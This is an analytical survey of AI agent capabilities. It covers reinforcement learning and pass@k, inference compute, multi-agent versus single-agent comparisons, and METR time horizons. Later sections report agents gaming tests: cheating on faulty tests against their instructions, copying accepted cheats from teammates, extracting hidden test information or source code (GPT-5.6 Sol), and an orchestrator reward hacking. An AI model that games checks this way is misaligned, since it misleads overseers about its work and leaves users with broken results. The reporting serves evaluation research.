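Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. If a pretrained model solves a problem 2% of the time, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but 128 attempts have a 92% chance of including a success. Training that raises the rate to 60% therefore greatly increases pass@1 but barely changes pass@128. If training also lowers the rate on another problem from 2% to zero, the trained model can score lower than the pretrained model on pass@128.

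Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models could solve. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound chain of thought.

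Some 2026 experiments support them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that an untrained small model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 school mathematics problems that it normally got right only after training. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tested physics problems in which a familiar formula no longer applies. Training raised overall scores but rarely fixed the kinds of problem that the base model had never solved in 64 attempts, and changing the reward or training for longer didn't help. This fits the training method, in which a model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong.

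The main reply was that the training had been too short. ProRL, a 2025 study, reported that a model given prolonged reinforcement learning could solve some problems that its base model missed even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how to keep such a run going. NVIDIA's engineers used about 16,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They dropped questions that the model always or never got right, and periodically reset the reference copy that keeps the model from changing too much. Scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But these scores are for single attempts, so they can't show on their own whether the model gained a new ability.

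No one knows exactly what text ordinary models were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training tiny models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. (This is Xiang Yue of Carnegie Mellon, not the Yue of the earlier study.) Pretraining covered problems of 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as the skeptics had found. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations. So training did enable the model to solve harder problems, provided that the practice problems were just beyond what it could already solve reliably.

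Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed such an extension in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a model on puzzles in which fixed rules turn strings of letters into other strings, one rule at a time, and then rewarded it for reaching the right final letter. The harder puzzles were too long to solve one rule at a time within the model's output limit. Given 1,024 attempts at each of 80 such problems, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of them, and none in the two hardest groups. After the reward training, the model could reliably solve problems from those two groups within 16 attempts.

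The model had learned to merge steps. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can go from "bae" straight to "a". These shortcuts became more common than single steps after about 12,500 rounds of training. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions worked less well, because the model also copied any invalid steps they contained. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures, which discourages steps that are common in failures.

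Whether a merged step counts as new is partly a matter of definition, since it consists entirely of old rules. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes asking whether training makes already reachable behavior more reliable or expands what the model can reach. The shortcuts look like capability creation by that test, at least within any practical number of attempts.

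What reinforcement learning adds can also depend on the training that comes before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning widened the range of solvable problems when applied directly to a partly pretrained model, but not when supervised training came first. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems at or just past the model's limit, then continued with reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions may explain some of the gain, since Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can add new reasoning patterns.

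The evidence for agents is newer and more limited. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. With 64 attempts on each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved 5 that the base agent never did and failed 1 that the base agent had solved. The researchers call this a genuine expansion, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. On 100 mathematics problems that the training had not covered, the agent gained 3 and lost 3, which suggests how much such counts vary by chance. *KARL* (2026) reports gains for search agents at every number of attempts, including on some questions that the base model had failed 16 times out of 16, but those questions were part of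 the training data.

### From checkable tasks to judgment tasks

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, so its value for general autonomy depends on how far the gains spread to other tasks. Within programming they spread well. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks with hidden tests, and the model improved on all six other benchmarks it was tried on, by 4.7 to 20 points. On one made up of software builds that take hours, it completed 5 of 20, up from 1. But all six benchmarks test coding, and the habits that changed were ones that the training tasks rewarded.

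Judgment tasks are a harder test. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved performance outside mathematics, while supervised training on mathematics did not. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of that improvement. They trained copies of a small pretrained model on 5,000 prompts each, with the same optimizer, and varied only the prompts and the reward. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, scored by an automatic checker, and another on open-ended conversation, scored by a reward model.

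The mathematics-trained and conversation-trained copies did about equally well in mathematics, rising from 71.6% to roughly 79% on a standard benchmark. They differed widely on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests. The untrained model won 4% of comparisons, the mathematics-trained copy 30% and the conversation-trained copy 61%. Training on more checkable material did not close this gap, since a model from another project, trained on 46 times as many prompts with checkable answers, also won only 30%.

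Training on checkable tasks therefore carries over to conversation only partly. Even this result may overstate the transfer, since a raw pretrained model answers requests badly and almost any training will improve its replies. Conversation is also an imperfect proxy for judgment. A reward model can predict which of two replies people would prefer, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. The experiment used small models and single replies, with no tools, so it doesn't show how a large agent would handle a decision in the middle of a long task.

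### Returns to more inference compute

Developers can also improve results without more training by letting a model work longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how much this helps. They gave models from 2025 and early 2026 much larger compute budgets than usual, summarized old context when it grew too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, they told the model after each submission whether its answer was right or, on the medical test, gave it a partial score.

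| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
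| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, and one more than 600 times as large still added almost nothing. HealthBench is also the benchmark closest to a judgment task, since a model grades the answers against criteria that physicians wrote. Models varied widely around the averages for mathematics and expert questions, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. In a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

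Newer models generally used the extra budget better and solved harder problems with it. A score measured at one modest budget can therefore understate what a current model could do with a larger one, and the gap may grow with each generation.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without it. The result without feedback is more relevant to unattended work, but even that overstates the gain, because the scoring counted a problem as solved if any submission was correct, while an agent working alone has to choose which answer to hand over. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models reached the right answer and kept it.

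A company that leaves an agent alone with its billing program would also want to know whether the agent will stop and ask when an instruction is unclear, and how much harm it will do if it guesses wrong. It could, for example, send thousands of customers the wrong due date. These experiments can't show either, because the researchers chose well-defined tasks and ran them where a failed attempt only wasted computing time.

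## Experiments on what several agents add over one

Suppose a model answers a misleading yes-or-no question correctly only 30% of the time. If five copies answer independently, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A majority vote is right only if three or more copies are right, and the chance of that is 16%, which is worse than asking one copy. If each copy were right 70% of the time, the vote would be right 84% of the time.

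Extra attempts at a hard problem therefore help only if there is a way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and real checks are imperfect. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, and the copies keep trying until a check accepts an answer. If the check accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong answers, 81% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts half of the wrong answers instead, only 46% are right.

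Voting does better when a question has many possible answers, because the wrong votes are spread among them and the right answer can still win with 30% of the votes. This is how voting raised scores on the AIME. But the calculation depends on the copies making mistakes independently, and five copies that share a misconception do no better than one.

All of these gains come from running the model five times rather than from teamwork, since the copies never communicate. An experiment can measure what communication or division of labor adds only if the single agent gets as much compute as the team, and many published comparisons give it less.

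### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a well-known example. A lead agent saves its research plan outside its context window, which cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. It sends subagents to search different topics at the same time, and when they report back, it decides whether to send more. Finally, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

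A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

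The single agent and the multi-agent system did not have equal compute. In Anthropic's data, single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%.

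Those percentages are correlations from a different test, so they don't establish how much of the 90.2% gain came from compute and how much from teamwork. A single agent also can't always use four times as many tokens, because its context window fills up. Agents in a team have separate windows, so together they could use more compute than a single agent could, at least as Anthropic had built it.

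Some of the agents' work was also wasted. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions, and the subagents distracted one another with updates. Given a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The engineers then wrote rules for the lead agent, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact and more than 10 subagents for complex research. They thought most programming work was a poor fit for multiple agents because agents could do fewer parts of it in parallel.

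### Comparisons at equal compute

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five kinds of team the same allowance of thinking tokens, which are tokens spent on reasoning rather than on prompts or final answers. They tested models from three families on questions that required several facts in sequence. One kind of team had a planner and workers who each took one step in turn, another had two debaters, and another had several independent workers and a judge.

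With an allowance of only 100 tokens, the teams mostly did better, but no model could reason usefully with so few. From 500 tokens up, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied for best. With 1,000 tokens it averaged 41.8%, compared with 38.8% for debate and 37.9% for the step-by-step team. By 10,000 tokens debate had almost caught up, with 42.0% to the single agent's 42.6%. The single agent generally used less of its allowance than the teams did, so comparing them at equal allowances, if anything, understates its performance.

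Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that team members write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes, so an ideal reader would always prefer the full material. Real models are not ideal readers, and a good summary might help them by leaving out distractions.

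To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text the agents worked from. The single agent was still ahead when 30% of the tokens were replaced by random ones, but the step-by-step team was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what an agent meets in a long job, never put the team ahead. The agents also had no tools, so the experiments don't cover a team that searches a hundred websites at once.

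In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) checked how nine published studies had chosen their comparisons. In 123 cases, a team of agents beat a model that answered once and was also compared with a set of independent samples, usually combined by a vote. The team's advantage disappeared against the independent samples in 53 of these cases. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single run averaged 67.0% and a five-agent debate 71.5%, but a vote on the answers the five agents gave before any discussion scored 74.7%. Six of the nine studies were skeptical by design, so the proportions may not hold for the field as a whole.

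Debate is expensive because agents have to read as well as write. If K agents debate for T rounds and read one another's latest messages after the first round, the debate costs as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent samples, where r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes itself. For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, that is 23 samples. In an experiment with a small open model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that such a debate scored 56.7% on a set of multiple-choice questions. A vote among 16 independent samples scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error.

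The debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. This result is more worrying for unattended work, because disagreement among copies is a useful warning that a person should look at the answer, and debate often removed that warning.

*PACE* also gives a simple model of why discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Accuracy then moves toward a ÷ (a + b). If discussion corrects 30% of wrong agents but makes 20% of right agents wrong, a team's accuracy moves toward 60% wherever it starts. A team that starts at 40% improves, while one that starts at 75% falls to 67.5% after one round.

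Communication can still help if the agents know different things, if an outside check filters their changes, or if they are different models that make different mistakes. Different information alone is not enough. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five agents each saw only part of the evidence, and the evidence they all had pointed to a wrong answer. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. The five debaters, who could have put the same evidence together, were right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. All five mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases. A stronger model might share more, but the result shows how much accuracy a team can lose by splitting up evidence that one agent could have read in full.

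### Divisible and sequential work

Question-answering tests leave out much of what agents do. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks that required agents to act, see the result and adapt. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each team as a whole the same maximum number of rounds as a single agent. This matched their resources only approximately, because teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to reach the same performance.

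Two of the arrangements show how widely the results varied. In a lead-agent team, one agent assigned the work and reviewed it. In a team of separate agents, members worked alone and the software joined their outputs without a vote or comparison. The changes are relative to a single agent's success rate, so +80.8% in finance means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Tasks | One agent's success | Lead-agent team | Separate agents |
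|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Teams of peers did best at web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all tasks and team types, the average change was −0.3%.

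The financial questions could be split among agents, with one reading the news on regulation, another reading the company's filings and a third studying its operations, without waiting for one another. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the item. A lead-agent team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third member did any necessary work.

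Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. That fits the simple model of debate, in which discussion helps a weak team and harms a strong one. But the threshold may not hold generally. Financial analysis is below it and Minecraft above it, so with only six sets of tasks it is hard to separate the effect of the starting score from that of the sequence. Command-line work is also below the threshold, yet the lead-agent team still did much worse on it. The statistical model behind the rule picked the best arrangement in 87% of the held-out test cases, but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores.

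The study reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and lead-agent teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's log, not how often teams fail. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as one agent. The token-based measure also had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors, such as efficiency.

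Adding agents to a large team increases token use even when the work divides well. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents building web applications, found that token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents. Beyond that, both use per agent and total use rose as the team grew. Tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the applications, so eight is not necessarily the best team size.

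### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the logs of seven multi-agent systems, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

The list has become a standard reference. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies it and reports shares that suggest many of the failures have little to do with teamwork. The most common was repeating steps that an agent had already taken (15.7%), followed by acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%), and a single agent can do both. Failures that require a second agent were rare, with agents ignoring another agent's input in 1.9% of cases and withholding information in 0.8%. Missing, incomplete or wrong checks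 made up 17.3%.

Without running single agents on the same tasks, researchers can't tell from such a list how many of the failures came from using a team. The newer classification in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same behavior occurs in discussions that reach the right one.

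The systems Cemri and colleagues studied ran on models that are now old, and some of the faults were in the systems' design. Changing one system's workflow while keeping the same model raised its success rate by 9.4%. Other faults seem to come from having several agents work together. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from agents that estimated probabilities. In one case, the group dropped a correct minority view because other agents criticized it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

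### Training a model to direct subagents

Anthropic's engineers used written rules to stop their lead agent from creating too many subagents, while Moonshot trained K2.5's orchestrator to decide how many to create. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that the company kept the subagents' weights fixed during this training. If all the agents had learned at once, Moonshot could not have told from a wrong final answer whether the orchestrator had delegated badly or a subagent had made a mistake.

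The reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (subagents created) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

Moonshot added the first part because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself, one step at a time. But rewarding the orchestrator for creating subagents can lead to reward hacking, where it creates dozens of them with nothing useful to do. The second part counters this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that by the end the reward depended only on the result.

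Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps" instead of the total number of steps. For each stage of a job, it added the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents that take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41, although the agents took 63 in total. Splitting the 40-step part equally between two subagents reduces the count to 21, whereas adding a fourth subagent for a trivial task leaves it at 41.

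This measures time rather than compute. On broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and its score rose from 72.8% to 79.0%, but the company didn't hold the total amount of work equal. The figures in Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.5*, give a better idea of what the team itself added. On BrowseComp, a single agent scored 60.6% and the swarm 78.4%. A single agent with better context management scored 74.9%, so most of the 17.8-point gain was available without a team. This supports the view that much of the benefit of subagents comes from their separate context windows.

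K2.5 was the only industrial system covered in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* whose developer had publicly described training an orchestrator this way. Moonshot, its developer, has not released enough detail for others to repeat the training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning to delegate.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

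Agents that read one another's work can also pick up bad habits from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and registered the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents from tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test cases, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong value that the test expected.

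Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, and an automatic system labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents differed in the text they could read, but all had the same tools and the same limit of 20 tool calls, so extra compute can't explain the result.

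In new teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, even though their record was empty and gave them no example of cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given the same sentence, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and instructions without that sentence.

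Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. The accepted label seems to act as permission, but even without it, agents can learn from the code how to get past the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

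Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbors' code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12%. In the smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, but 82% did when the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat.

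Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one). But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid points out that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. All the tasks had a deliberately broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages don't measure how often agents cheat this way in ordinary use.

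The results matter for any team that relies on agents to check one another. Calculations of how much repeated attempts help assume that agents fail independently, but agents that copy a cheat accepted by an automatic check fail together. A faulty check can therefore do more damage in a team than with one agent, because its approval also influences the other agents that read the record.

### When a team needs less human help

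These experiments measured accuracy, cost and time, which bear on autonomy only indirectly. None counted how often a person had to step in. A team of agents acts more independently than one agent if it takes over something a person would otherwise do, such as dividing up the job, checking the parts or deciding when the work is good enough.

Running five copies of an agent and taking a vote doesn't do this. The vote may be right more often, which can justify leaving the agents alone for longer, but giving one agent more compute might do the same. A trained orchestrator comes closer, because it decides how to divide the work without rules written for each kind of job. Handing over the checking is harder, because a second agent can replace a person's approval only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses and the team then corrects them.

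Suppose the company in the billing example wants to find and repair every date calculation in several hundred files. Subagents can search separate folders at the same time, reliable tests can check each repair, and the developer can read one report instead of directing the search. A team of agents could reduce the supervision needed here, especially if the files wouldn't fit in one agent's context window.

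Using several agents for the same large job could also cause a problem that a single agent would not. If an old test still expects the wrong due date of 3 March, one subagent might write that date into the code to make the test pass. Once the system accepts the change, other subagents may copy the approach in their own folders. The developer would then have to find and undo the same mistake in dozens of files that had all passed their tests.

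## Measuring autonomy by the length of tasks an agent can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can do without help is the time horizon, which METR, a research nonprofit, introduced in March 2025. An agent with a 50% time horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The time horizon doesn't measure how much independence people allow agents in practice.

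### How METR calculates a time horizon

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires contractors with about five years' experience on average to finish it as quickly as they can. The contractors generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers repair a billing bug in 20, 30 and 45 minutes, it counts as a 30-minute task, because the cube root of 20 × 30 × 45 is 30.

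METR next puts the model in a scaffold, using a small set of practice tasks to choose the scaffold and fix obvious problems. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set. An agent that repairs the billing bug in five of the six runs has a success rate of 83% on that 30-minute task.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's success to the logarithm of human time:

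ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h ÷ t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of t lowers the left side, the log-odds of success, by b. METR estimates h and b from the results on all the tasks together.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, each time task length doubles. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer than 8 hours, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance of success is about 23%. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39, which is 2.3 doublings below 8 hours, so the 80% horizon is about 1.6 hours. The 99% horizon is less than two and a half minutes.

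METR publishes the 50% and 80% time horizons but not the 99% one. Measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar.

### What an eight-hour horizon means

An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long they take a person. People often mistake it for how long the agent can keep working. *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, described METR's test as measuring how many hours an agent can work continuously without human intervention. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might need only one or two hours for a task that takes a person eight. Another agent could run for a week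 without completing a task.

A developer cannot lengthen an agent's time horizon by giving it more of the same work. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could solve them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

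At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate can also vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could tell in advance which of its jobs resembled the first group could expect GPT-5 to succeed at them much more than half the time.

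The humans in METR's comparison are contractors who know nothing about the code beyond the instructions, and METR likens them to a new hire or a freelancer. The company's own developer, who has worked on the billing program for years, might finish an "eight-hour" task in a few hours. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons were different.

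### From one hour to a working week

METR's first paper, by Kwa and colleagues, found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it slightly more than tripled each year. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

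The estimates below are from the revised suite. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
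| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The new tasks, drawn from the same fields as the old ones, also shortened the measured doubling time for recent models by about a fifth. It dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made progress between them look faster. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at seven months, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

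METR also changed its testing software, which had a smaller effect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse on the old tasks in the new software, probably because the scaffold used there suited them less.

By early 2026, the best models could complete most of the tasks in the suite. Cotra described it as nearly saturated and did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take humans. In May, METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

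On a logistic curve, a small change in success rate on the longest tasks can greatly change the estimated horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of 30-hour tasks, which are about the longest in the suite. With a slope of 0.6, its 50% horizon would be about 150 hours. If it succeeded at 90% of them, the horizon would be about 380 hours. METR would have no tasks near either length to test the estimate. Among 31 long tasks, that difference of ten percentage points is about three tasks.

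METR's next update, on 20 November 2026, added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information, the main results were that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase a year.

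That is near the top of the range Cotra expected. In January she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. But these horizons are for a 50% success rate. If the slope were 0.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 8 hours at 80% success. At the reported pace, newer agents would take a little over eight months to reach 40 hours at 80% success.

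### Runs in which the agent cheats

In June 2026, between the two versions of the suite, METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR scored detected cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it scored cheating as success. 新智元 reported uncertainty intervals that stretched from 5 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

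METR (2026) reported that Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In some runs, Sol included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

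METR normally uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. If METR misses a cheat, the run still counts as a success, so the time horizon depends partly on how good the search is. METR also thinks the instructions in its scaffold can affect how often a model cheats.

Neither scoring method measures the model's true ability. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11 hours may be too low. But the higher figure would be useless to a developer who left Sol alone with the billing program, because a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug leaves customers with the wrong due date. Even the lower figure doesn't capture the full harm of cheating, because it counts a cheat the same as an honest failure, which is easier to notice.

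Sol's result also shows how cheating and saturation make each other worse. When an agent already succeeds at most of the suite, its horizon depends heavily on the few long tasks where it still fails. If it cheats on some of those and METR accepts the results, its estimated horizon becomes far longer than the longest task. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR stated openly that the measurement depended on how it treated cheating.

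### Whether reasoning training explains the faster trend

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, estimates that the length of tasks agents can finish grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so reasoning training is an obvious explanation. Reasoning training also suits METR's tasks, because a program can score each one.

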